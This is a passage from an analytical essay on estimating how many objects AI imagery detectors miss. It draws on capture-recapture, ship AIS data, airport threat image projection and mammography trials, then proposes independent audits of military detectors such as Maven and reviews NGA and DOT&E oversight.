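It seems more likely that the searches had some of the same weaknesses. A low, collapsed wall of the same stone as the hillside is hard for both people and the network to detect. People also chose the network's training examples, partly by looking at satellite images and partly from sites they already knew, so the examples probably included few ruins of the kind people tend to overlook. If the network did worse on the sites that the experts missed, more than 201 sites remain unfound and its recall is below 61%.

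A hypothetical example shows how large this error can be. Suppose 600 tanks stand in the open and 400 are under netting. A detector and a team of analysts search separately, and each finds 90% of the tanks in the open and 20% of those under netting.

| | In the open | Under netting | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Found by the detector | 540 | 80 | 620 |
| Found by the analysts | 540 | 80 | 620 |
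| Found by both | 486 | 16 | 502 |
| Missed by both | 6 | 256 | 262 |

The detector's true recall is 62%, but capture-recapture on the combined counts estimates it at 502/620, or 81%. It also estimates that 28 tanks were missed by both searches, when the true number is 262. These estimates are wrong because both searches do badly on the same kind of tank, so they are not independent overall, even though they are independent within each kind.

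Separate calculations for the two kinds give the right answers, 90% and 20%. A unit should therefore calculate recall separately for each type of terrain, class of object and degree of concealment that it can distinguish. But no calculation can account for tanks that neither search has any chance of finding.

The archaeologists could have made a rough check with data they already had. To train the network, they had inspected 5,000 squares chosen at random from a larger area of about 11,500 square kilometres, and had found ruins in 47 of them. About a dozen of those 47 should lie in the area that both searches covered. If the experts' survey and the network had both missed the ruins in several of these squares, it would be hard to argue that few sites remained unfound.

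### Matching the lists

Capture-recapture also depends on deciding correctly when two finds are the same object. GeoPACHA recorded each site as a single point near its centre and grouped all ruins within 100 metres of one another. The experts and the network had also used different images, so positions didn't line up exactly. The team therefore counted a site as found if the network had flagged a square within 100 metres of its point.

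A generous matching rule can count a false alarm as a find. Suppose that in 20 of the 453 matches, the network had flagged a rock or a modern house near a ruin. Correcting those matches would raise the estimated number of sites missed by both from 201 to 225 and lower the network's estimated recall from 61% to 58%. A strict rule can count one site twice, once as found only by the experts and once as found only by the network. If this had happened to 20 sites, correcting it would lower the number missed by both to 168 and raise the network's recall to 64%.

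Deciding which objects were visible matters even more. If the team had counted the 102 excluded sites as misses, the network would have found 54% of the experts' sites instead of 61%. Excluding ruins under cloud is right if the aim is to measure the detector, but reviewers could also exclude a faint ruin that a careful person would have seen. Tanks move, so both searches have to use the same image or images taken moments apart. Otherwise, a tank that drove away will look like a miss.

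A military unit could do the equivalent by comparing the detector's flags with a reference search. Capture-recapture uses the detector's finds to estimate how many objects the analysts overlook, whereas the calculation for sampled tiles needs that figure from elsewhere. The archaeologists' area is as large as twelve of the invented satellite strips, and searching it would take 33 hours at ten seconds for each 500-metre square.

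The result is precise only if the search finds many objects. With 453 matches among the experts' 742 sites, the 95% range for the network's recall runs from about 57% to 65%. With 9 matches among 15 sites, it would run from 32% to 84%. Searching places known to hold many tanks would find more objects, but it could overstate recall because the detector may do better there than elsewhere.

### Ships that broadcast their position

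An independent record can replace the second search. Many ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Researchers can compare these broadcasts with the ships that software has detected in satellite radar images. A broadcasting ship that was in the image but that the software did not detect is a miss.

Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, did this with 24 images of fishing grounds in the Indian and Pacific Oceans. Broadcasting ships appeared in the images 529 times, and the software detected them 391 times, or 74%. The detection rate was about 20% for ships 20 metres long and over 90% for ships 60 metres long. Another 102 detections matched no broadcasting ship and were probably "dark" vessels, which don't broadcast.

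Simple capture-recapture would estimate that 138 × 102 / 391, or 36, ships appeared in neither source. But the team knew that small ships are harder to detect, so it estimated the lengths of the 102 dark vessels from the radar images and corrected for those the software was likely to miss at each length. This gave about 191 dark vessels in all, of which 89 were in neither source. The software's recall for dark vessels would then be 53%, compared with 74% for ships that broadcast. The simple estimate of unseen ships was less than half the corrected one because it relied on dark vessels being as easy to detect as ships that broadcast.

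Even 53% may be too high. Kroodsma and colleagues warn that dark vessels may reflect radar differently, for example if their hulls are made of other materials, and their method doesn't correct for this.

The transponder record also needed a lot of cleaning. Positions could be minutes or hours older than the image, so the team used a year of global ship movements to estimate where each ship had probably gone. Crews had also attached transponders to their fishing lines, and more than 900 of these were probably within the images. If the team had mistaken them for ships, the radar would have seemed to miss most of the fleet. *DAS-AIS Association Patterns for Vessel Monitoring on an Operational Subsea Fibre Link* (2026), which used a seabed cable to detect ships, likewise concludes that AIS should not be treated as exact ground truth.

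*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, used transponders to set the detection threshold as well as to measure recall. The satellites' radar images changed over the years, so the team adjusted the threshold for each of five periods to keep detecting 60% of ships between 15 and 20 metres long. They could not have made this adjustment from a review log. The software detected over 95% of ships longer than 50 metres and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, though it did worse when ships were less than a kilometre apart. But recall was measured only on ships that broadcast their position, and 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking.

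Transponder records are also incomplete as training labels. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (2026) uses AIS to label radar images and acknowledges that dark vessels inevitably end up among the examples of empty sea. *xView3-SAR* (2022), a collection of 991 radar images for training ship detectors, combines AIS with checks by expert analysts so that detectors can learn from dark vessels too.

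An army could do something similar with its own vehicles. During an exercise, it could record their positions with trackers, run the detector on satellite images of the training area and count the vehicles it failed to flag. This would be cheap and could cover hundreds of vehicles in all weather. But it would measure recall on friendly models, parked in familiar ways by crews who may have no reason to hide from their own satellites.

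For enemy equipment, the independent record might be radio signals. An air-defence radar reveals its position when it transmits, and analysts could check whether the detector flagged it in an image taken at that time. A crew that keeps its radar switched off probably also camouflages it more carefully, so recall measured on transmitting radars is likely to be higher than recall on silent ones.

### Planted targets

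Airports measure misses with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer reports it. The officer then learns immediately whether the threat was artificial. Because the location of every artificial threat is known, the software can count the ones that officers miss.

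In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these insertions, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags contained an artificial threat. Roughly 100 insertions gave a reasonably reliable score for one officer, unless officers found nearly all of them. The scores also predicted how officers did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study had found a modest correlation between such scores and covert test results in one dataset and none in another.

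Scores on artificial threats can predict which officers do better without accurately measuring the share of real threats they find. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one airport found 88% of the artificial threats. But when 51 officers rated a sample of the images, they judged that 34% looked artificial in some way or showed an unrealistic scene. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. Spotting a gun that appears to float raises an officer's score, but it may be weak evidence that the officer would spot one packed between books.

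Planted threats can also be too hard to find. In 2015, undercover American testers got banned items through airport screening in 67 of 70 tests, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. That is a detection rate of 4%. But Good Morning America reports that the head of the screening agency had told Congress two years earlier that testers knew its procedures exactly and could hide items in ways that even the best terrorists couldn't. The 88% and the 4% come from different countries and kinds of test, so they can't be compared directly, and neither is the share of real attackers that officers would stop.

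A unit could use threat image projection, which tests people, to estimate how many visible tanks its analysts overlook when they search sampled tiles. To test the detector, software could insert pictures of tanks into satellite images before the detector processes them. But the detector might respond to the edges of the inserted picture or to a shadow pointing the wrong way, which could make its recall look too high or too low.

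Parking real vehicles on a test range avoids those flaws. Testers know where every vehicle is, can hide some under nets or trees, and can have a satellite photograph them in different seasons. The images of inert mines on the ground that Lekhak's team used are a similar test on a small scale. The Army's 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, where the detector found a decommissioned tank, is another. But one find in one attempt shows only that recall was at least 5%, with 95% confidence.

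Planted vehicles have a big advantage over random sampling when targets are rare, because testers don't have to search for them. If the detector finds 29 out of 29, its recall on such vehicles is at least 90%, with 95% confidence. Showing the same for the invented detector by random sampling took about 33,700 empty tiles. The 90% figure holds only if the 29 vehicles are independent tests. If they all stand in one field under the same kind of net in a single image, the detector may find or miss them together, and the result is weak evidence about other fields.

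The result also depends on how well testers imitate the enemy. They can copy camouflage their army has already detected, but they may not know about methods that have fooled it.

### Objects that come to light later

Cancer researchers can count some misses by waiting for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result but before the next screening is due, often because the patient has noticed symptoms. A test that misses many cancers should be followed by more interval cancers.

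*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial, the latest large trial to use this measure. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software sent lower-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. The table gives the results. Its first and third rows are calculated from the others.

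| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| All known cancers | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Both groups had a specificity of 98.5%, so the AI group's higher sensitivity didn't come with more false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but it was enough to answer the trial's main question by showing that AI-supported screening was not much worse than the standard method. Lund University, which ran the trial, says AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

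The trial doesn't support accept-or-reject review, because a radiologist read every examination, including those the software classified as low-risk. The 80.5% is the sensitivity of radiologists and software together.

Relying on later discovery can undercount misses, as the trial's totals of known cancers show. Because the trial assigned women at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer, yet the AI group had about 1.2 more known cancers per 1,000 women. Some of that difference may be chance. The rest suggests that screening missed some cancers in the standard group that had not caused symptoms by the end of the follow-up. If the standard group had as many cancers as the AI group, its sensitivity was about 62%, not 74%. Some of the extra cancers may have grown too slowly to ever do harm, but they would still count as misses if they were visible.

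Counting cancers found later can also overstate misses, because some interval cancers weren't visible at the time of screening. The MASAI team's leader said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team is still checking which ones radiologists can see on the earlier images. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software had given its highest risk score to the earlier screening examination for about 45% of interval cancers. This suggests that something was often visible, although a high score for a whole examination doesn't prove that the software had picked out the cancer.

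The length of the follow-up also affects the result. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study of Google's software, followed women for 39 months and put the sensitivity of the first human reader at 43.7% and that of the software at 54.1%. Those figures are much lower than MASAI's, partly because they measure one reader or the software alone. A longer follow-up also gives more missed cancers time to appear and new cancers more time to grow.

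In war, a missed launcher may come to light when it fires, when troops capture its position or when a prisoner describes where it stood. Analysts can then check the last earlier image of that place to see whether the launcher was visible and whether the detector flagged it. If the launcher arrived after the image was taken, the detector didn't miss it. Analysts who know where the launcher stood may see it in a smudge that nobody could have recognised at the time, so they should judge the image mixed in with others, without knowing which one shows the launcher's position.

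Recall estimated from the objects that come to light can still be too low or too high. Suppose a detector flags 30 visible launchers, and strikes destroy 27 of them before they can fire. The other 3 fire. The detector misses 40 more launchers, of which 9 fire and 31 never do. Counting only the launchers that fired gives a recall of 3 out of 12, or 25%. Adding the 27 destroyed ones gives 30 out of 39, or 77%. The true figure is 30 out of 70, or 43%, but nobody would know it unless the other 31 launchers were also found.

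## What an independent audit would require

Random samples, second searches and planted targets can all be used to estimate recall, but the people running the test can raise the estimate without falsifying anything. They can test on clear summer images, let searchers see the detector's boxes, or decide that a faint object the detector missed wasn't visible. A commander who relies on the estimate therefore needs to know who made those choices.

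### Who makes the choices

An independent auditor chooses the imagery, controls the reference search, and reports neither to the detector's developer nor to the unit that uses it.

The auditor needs a complete list of the images the detector processed in order to draw a sample. If the unit picks the images instead, the auditor can't tell what it left out. The auditor can check the list against the satellite operator's records. If those records show 1,200 images of a region in March and the unit's archive holds 950, the auditor has to find out what happened to the other 250 before sampling.

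To control the search, the auditor would appoint searchers who have never seen the detector's flags, set how long they spend on each tile, and write the rule for what counts as visible before they start. Developers will argue that some missed objects were too faint for anyone to recognise, and sometimes they will be right. Reviewers who don't know which objects the detector flagged should settle these disputes by judging flagged and missed objects mixed together.

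The auditor's income shouldn't depend on a good result. A company that tests detectors for the programme office and hopes to win the next contract has a reason to avoid reporting poor results, even if nobody asks it to.

The detector also has to stay the same throughout the test. The auditor could proceed like this:

1. The developer hands over the model and threshold that the unit used on the imagery. The auditor computes a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters the file.
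2. The auditor draws a random sample from the full list of images.
3. Searchers search the sample, and the auditor locks their list of objects.
4. The auditor runs the model on the sample and compares its flags with the list, and with the flags that the unit saved at the time.

If the new flags differ from the saved ones, the unit may have been using a different detector version or threshold. Because the imagery predates the audit, analysts' decisions on it show how they work when they aren't expecting a test.

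Objects that searchers find have to stay out of the training data until the audit ends. NGA would need to take some care with this because, according to MeriTalk, it feeds its analysts' structured observations back into its AI systems.

### What the unit has to keep

An auditor who arrives six months later can examine only what the unit has saved. The table lists the records needed and what the auditor couldn't establish without each one.

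| Record | What the auditor couldn't establish without it |
|---|---|
| All imagery, including frames without flags | Whether a missed object was visible |
| Every box and score, including those below the threshold | Whether the detector gave the object a low score or no box at all |
| Each threshold, with the dates of any changes | Whether a different threshold would have found the object |
| Each model version, with its dates of use | Which version missed the object |
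| Analysts' decisions | Whether an analyst rejected a correct flag |
| What was on screen | Whether an analyst could have noticed an unflagged object |

Most of these records take up little space. If the detector returned 100 boxes of 24 bytes each for every one of the 1,575 tiles in the hypothetical satellite strip, the full list would take up about 4 megabytes. The image itself, at two bytes per pixel, would take up about 2 gigabytes.

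Drone video takes far more storage. A unit that can't keep all of it could keep a random selection of hours, chosen before anyone watches them. If it keeps only the clips with flags, nobody will be able to measure recall later.

The record of what was on screen should include the area displayed and the zoom level. If an analyst opened the whole strip, which is 20,000 pixels wide, on a screen 2,000 pixels wide, a tank 14 pixels long would shrink to less than two. A log without these details would show that the analyst had viewed the image, even though nobody could have seen the tank at that size.

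Future satellites could discard the imagery an audit needs. Pierson recommends running detectors on board, where they can filter images as they are collected and reduce how much the satellite transmits. Suppose a satellite takes 10,000 frames a day and transmits only the 500 that its detector flags. If it discards the rest, no auditor can search them. Also transmitting a random 1% of the unflagged frames would add 95 frames a day, a 19% increase, and would give an auditor about 2,850 unflagged frames a month.

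### What the audit report should contain

Users need to know the detector's recall for each class of object, terrain, sensor and season, with a margin of error and the number of objects used to calculate each figure. If the audit covered three launchers and the detector found them all, reporting only "100%" would be misleading, because a detector with a recall of 37% would also find all three about one time in twenty.

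A report can't cover every combination of conditions. Five classes, four kinds of terrain, two sensors and four seasons make 160 combinations. If recall is around 80%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 62 objects, so covering all 160 combinations would take almost 10,000. An audit could not find enough examples of anything as rare as a missile launcher.

It is more practical to report recall for each class across all conditions, for each terrain across all classes, and so on. Every object then counts towards four figures, and about 310 objects would be enough if they divided evenly among the groups. But these averages can hide low recall for a particular combination. If the test included few vehicles in snowy woods, a detector could find 80% of vehicles in woods and 80% in snow but hardly any in snowy woods. The auditor should ask the unit which combinations matter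 most to its missions, test those separately, and mark the others "not measured".

The report should also give recall for the detector alone, for analysts alone, and for both together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an audit establishes that 400 tanks were visible in a set of images. The detector flagged 280 of them. In a normal ten-hour review, analysts accepted 266 of the 280 and noticed 12 of the 120 unflagged tanks. Other analysts searched without flags for ten hours. They had time to cover only a quarter of the imagery, where they found 80% of the tanks.

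| | Tanks found | Recall | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 280 | 70% | None |
| Analysts alone, in the same time | 80 | 20% | 10 hours |
| Analysts alone, searching everything | 320 | 80% | 40 hours |
| Detector and analysts together | 278 | 70% | 10 hours |

Any comparison between the detector and analysts has to state how much time the analysts had. If the detector finds 70% of the tanks, analysts might find 20% or 80% depending on their time, so a salesman or a sceptic could truthfully report whichever figure suited them.

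Recall is also almost the same with or without analysts, because they rejected 14 real tanks that the detector had flagged and noticed 12 that it had missed. Better training in judging flags might recover the 14, but it would not help find the 108 tanks that both the detector and the analysts missed.

If the auditor runs a new experiment to compare people with and without flags, half the participants should start with the flags, unlike in Taib's mammography experiment. The report should also state how many false alarms the detector raised per square kilometre.

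### NGA's accreditation scheme

NGA already examines detectors before they enter service, though it looks mainly at how developers built and tested them. In September 2024, it launched a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), where GEOINT means geospatial intelligence, or intelligence from imagery and maps. According to the announcement, accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures" (NGA, 2024).

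An accreditor can learn a lot this way, such as whether a company put tiles from the same satellite image in both its training and test sets. But a company could test its detector flawlessly on desert images and win accreditation, and the detector could still fail later on images of snow.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who presented the pilot as NGA's director, emphasised that positive identification needs good models. He said errors there could lead to an apology on behalf of the nation. This concern mostly involves false alarms and wrong labels. But DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* also quotes Whitworth on training models to spot anomalies "while we're not looking at a particular image". Misses matter most in that case, because no person is also searching the image.

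By May 2026, NGA was inviting companies to join a 90-day "computer vision model accreditation campaign" to validate their algorithms. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that accredited models count as vetted for operational use, which could help their makers win contracts. The campaign looks like a continuation of AGAIM, although the article doesn't use that name. *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies* (Camden, 2026) describes a continuing push for accreditation in July.

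None of these accounts mentions measuring recall on imagery from the field. NGA may do this without announcing it, but the word "vetted" alone is no reason to assume so. Ninety days is also too short to cover all four seasons, unless the testers use archived images.

NGA is poorly placed to audit detectors that it manages itself. In 2024 it ran the whole development pipeline for Maven's computer vision, according to DefenseScoop. It also gave its chief AI officer the job of both coordinating the agency's AI projects and governing them through AGAIM. The March 2026 order moving oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's AI office could give NGA some independence if it then tested detectors that another office managed. NGA is also more independent when it accredits a company's model, since it is then a customer rather than the developer.

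A planned contract may combine the roles again. GRAND CANYON, an opportunity NGA (2026) listed for a July industry day, would cover sourcing, testing and fielding AI models. If one contractor did all three jobs, it would be testing models it had chosen.

NGA pays for some separate testing. Govly's *Sole Source Extension for ACADIA Test and Evaluation Services at NGA* (2026) describes a contract that includes managing an "independent enterprise verification testing environment". An auditor might be able to use that environment, but the listed services cover image quality, data standards and test tools, and none of them concerns objects that detectors miss.

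### The Pentagon's test office

A more obvious place for an audit is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that oversees realistic tests of weapons. Its core responsibilities date from a 1983 law, and it reports independently to Congress and the head of the Pentagon. Its stated mission includes finding the operating conditions in which a system performs well or poorly. For a detector, that would mean measuring recall by terrain, season and sensor.

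The table of contents in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for Maven, but the office may still have examined it. The contents name fewer than 100 systems, while the office had 173 on its oversight list at the end of September 2025, so a system can be under oversight without having an entry. The criteria for oversight include a high cost, strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, and a critical role in combat, and Maven seems to meet at least the last two.

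Even the systems that DOT&E evaluates don't always get adequate tests. Of the 26 evaluations in fiscal 2025 that assessed the quality of testing, the office judged the testing adequate in 16, partially adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. Reasons for the lower ratings included systems entering service early without operational testing, and tests on versions that didn't represent the ones in the field. A detector would be prone to both problems if its developers retrained it overnight, as developers sometimes did in Ukraine.

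DOT&E also approved many test plans only with conditions. A common concern was that plans didn't cover enough of the operating environment, including arctic and tropical climates. Maven's detectors reportedly did badly in similar settings, snow and jungle.

Some of the office's plans would help an auditor. It wants to build diagnostics into software, which could record a detector's scores and what was on analysts' screens. It also intends to use data from contractors' own tests. That could save time and reveal faults early, but recall measured on images a contractor selected wouldn't be independent, even in an official evaluation.

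Congress could ask for an audit, since the public testimony it gets doesn't show how many objects are missed. In *National Security Space Programs* (Markham, 2026), written testimony to a House subcommittee, NGA's deputy director says that Maven produces "millions of detections" and has cut detection time by as much as 80% in some cases. The testimony gives no figure for accuracy, recall or misses. The time saved doesn't show whether recall is good, because analysts who stop searching the imagery themselves save the same amount of time however many objects the detector misses.

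### The case for fielding first

Pierson, who was NGA's director for analysis, instead argues in the 2026 paper that computer vision is mature and that the United States has "a shortage of fielded capability", not a shortage of oversight.

Pierson argues that no workforce can search the volume of imagery by hand, and that Project Maven, the war in Ukraine, Army exercises and commercial uses such as farming and logistics have shown that detectors work at scale. Pierson blames institutions for agencies' continued heavy reliance on manual searching. Analysts are personally accountable for their judgements and fear losing their role, acquisition rules freeze models at the point of approval, and no single official is responsible for putting the technology to use. Meanwhile, Pierson argues, China gains an advantage from watching large areas continuously, even if its systems don't classify every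 ship correctly.

Pierson has a point about the harm from delay. If nobody has time to search a set of images, the recall on them is zero, so a detector that finds 40% of the launchers would be a big improvement, even if nobody had measured its recall.

But Pierson gives no figure for recall or misses. The examples show that detectors have found targets, reduced manual work and sped up decisions, but a detector could do all of this while missing most of the objects in a region. The paper refers to models outperforming human-only workflows but gives no test results to support this. It also states that developers must validate a detector for targeting across sensors, conditions and time. Pierson therefore seems to use "mature" to mean that the technology is useful enough to field, which may well be true, not that its miss rate is known.

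A unit could follow much of Pierson's advice without waiting for an audit. It can use a detector's flags as leads without knowing the detector's recall, because analysts check each flag, but it needs to know the recall before treating an area without flags as empty.

Several of Pierson's recommendations would help an auditor, including common benchmarks, shared facilities for testing models across sensors, and written doctrine on auditing and on how a machine's errors affect finished intelligence. Pierson also wants every project to have explicit criteria for moving into service and a date on which it ends if it hasn't met them. Recall, measured by someone outside the project, could be one of those criteria.

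Pierson wants one official to have the power both to enforce the benchmarks and to push systems into service. The paper says the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also calls for single accountable leaders, along with aggressive timelines and measurable outcomes. An official who gets credit for fielding systems quickly shouldn't also evaluate them.

### Cleared auditors and public disclosure

The secrecy of the imagery and the programme doesn't have to prevent an audit. Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years, according to Kraus, but an auditor with a security clearance could still be given access.

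NGA already deals with outsiders through classified channels. Camden reports that the agency posted its July 2026 request for ideas on future analytic technologies only on a classified site, for people with top-secret clearance. Official testers also work in secret when they need to. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E produced a classified assessment of American missile defences in addition to its public annual report.

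A clearance alone may not be enough, though. Pierson describes relevant imagery as divided among classification levels, restricted compartments and organisations. An auditor without access to one compartment would have to leave its imagery out of the sample, and the audit report should say that the results don't cover that imagery.

Publishing the results is a separate decision. If a published table showed that a detector finds only 20% of launchers under a certain kind of net in snow, an opponent would know which nets to buy. Opponents can learn some of this by running commercial detectors on pictures of their own vehicles, and journalists have already reported Maven's trouble with snow and jungle. But an official table would be far more precise, so there is a good case for keeping the detailed results secret, at least until developers fix the weakness.

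The audit would be useful even if the public never saw the details, because the analysts and commanders who must decide what an image without flags means have clearances. The software could display the detector's latest recall figure for that region and season next to the image, or a notice that nobody has measured it.

The public could still learn that an audit took place, who did it, how the auditors drew the sample, how many objects it included, and whether anyone refused them access to records. None of this would help an opponent much. Publishing overall recall as a broad range, such as 50% to 75%, would reveal slightly more, but it would also let outsiders check claims that a detector is highly accurate.

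Secret audits can't give the public the same assurance as published ones. Suppose an auditor found that a detector missed most of the people standing near buildings. Officials might fix the problem or keep using the detector as it was, and the families of people killed in a strike wouldn't know which. Members of Congress with access to the results could press for changes, but everyone else would have to trust them to do it.

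### Time, imperfect evidence and human error

Analysts are already short of time, and an audit requires many hours of searching. Showing that the invented detector's recall was at least 90% took about 94 hours at ten seconds a tile. Having two people search every tile would double that to 187 hours, or about 0.5% of the roughly 40,000 hours a targeting cell of 20 people works in a year. If each tile took a minute, the share would be nearly 3%. The searchers should come from outside the unit anyway, so the auditor would supply most of these hours.

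The detector may also have saved enough time to make the search possible. If it cut a unit's searching from 1,000 hours to 200, the 80% reduction that Markham gives as the best case, 187 hours would be less than a quarter of the time saved. In a war, the unit may have no one free to search even that much. It could keep a random sample for an auditor to search later, although developers might have replaced the detector by the time the results arrived.

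No auditor will have a perfect list of the objects in the imagery, but an imperfect one can be enough to show that recall is poor. Suppose the detector correctly flagged 140 tanks in a set of images, and searchers found and confirmed another 60 that it missed. Recall is then at most 140 out of 200, or 70%, and any tanks that everyone overlooked would lower it further.

Showing that recall is good is harder because it requires estimating how many objects the searchers overlooked. An auditor who thinks the searchers found between 60% and 90% of the tanks the detector missed can report recall as a range, here 58% to 68%.

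Supporters of detectors may reply that people miss objects too. Pierson complains that agencies often hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts, and an audit that tested both on the same imagery would help to correct this. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that Maven has helped to improve models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it gives no figures and doesn't specify which people took part, what imagery they searched or how long they had.

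If a detector finds 60% of launchers and the available analysts would find only 50%, that is a good reason to use the detector, but a commander still has to allow for the 40% it misses.
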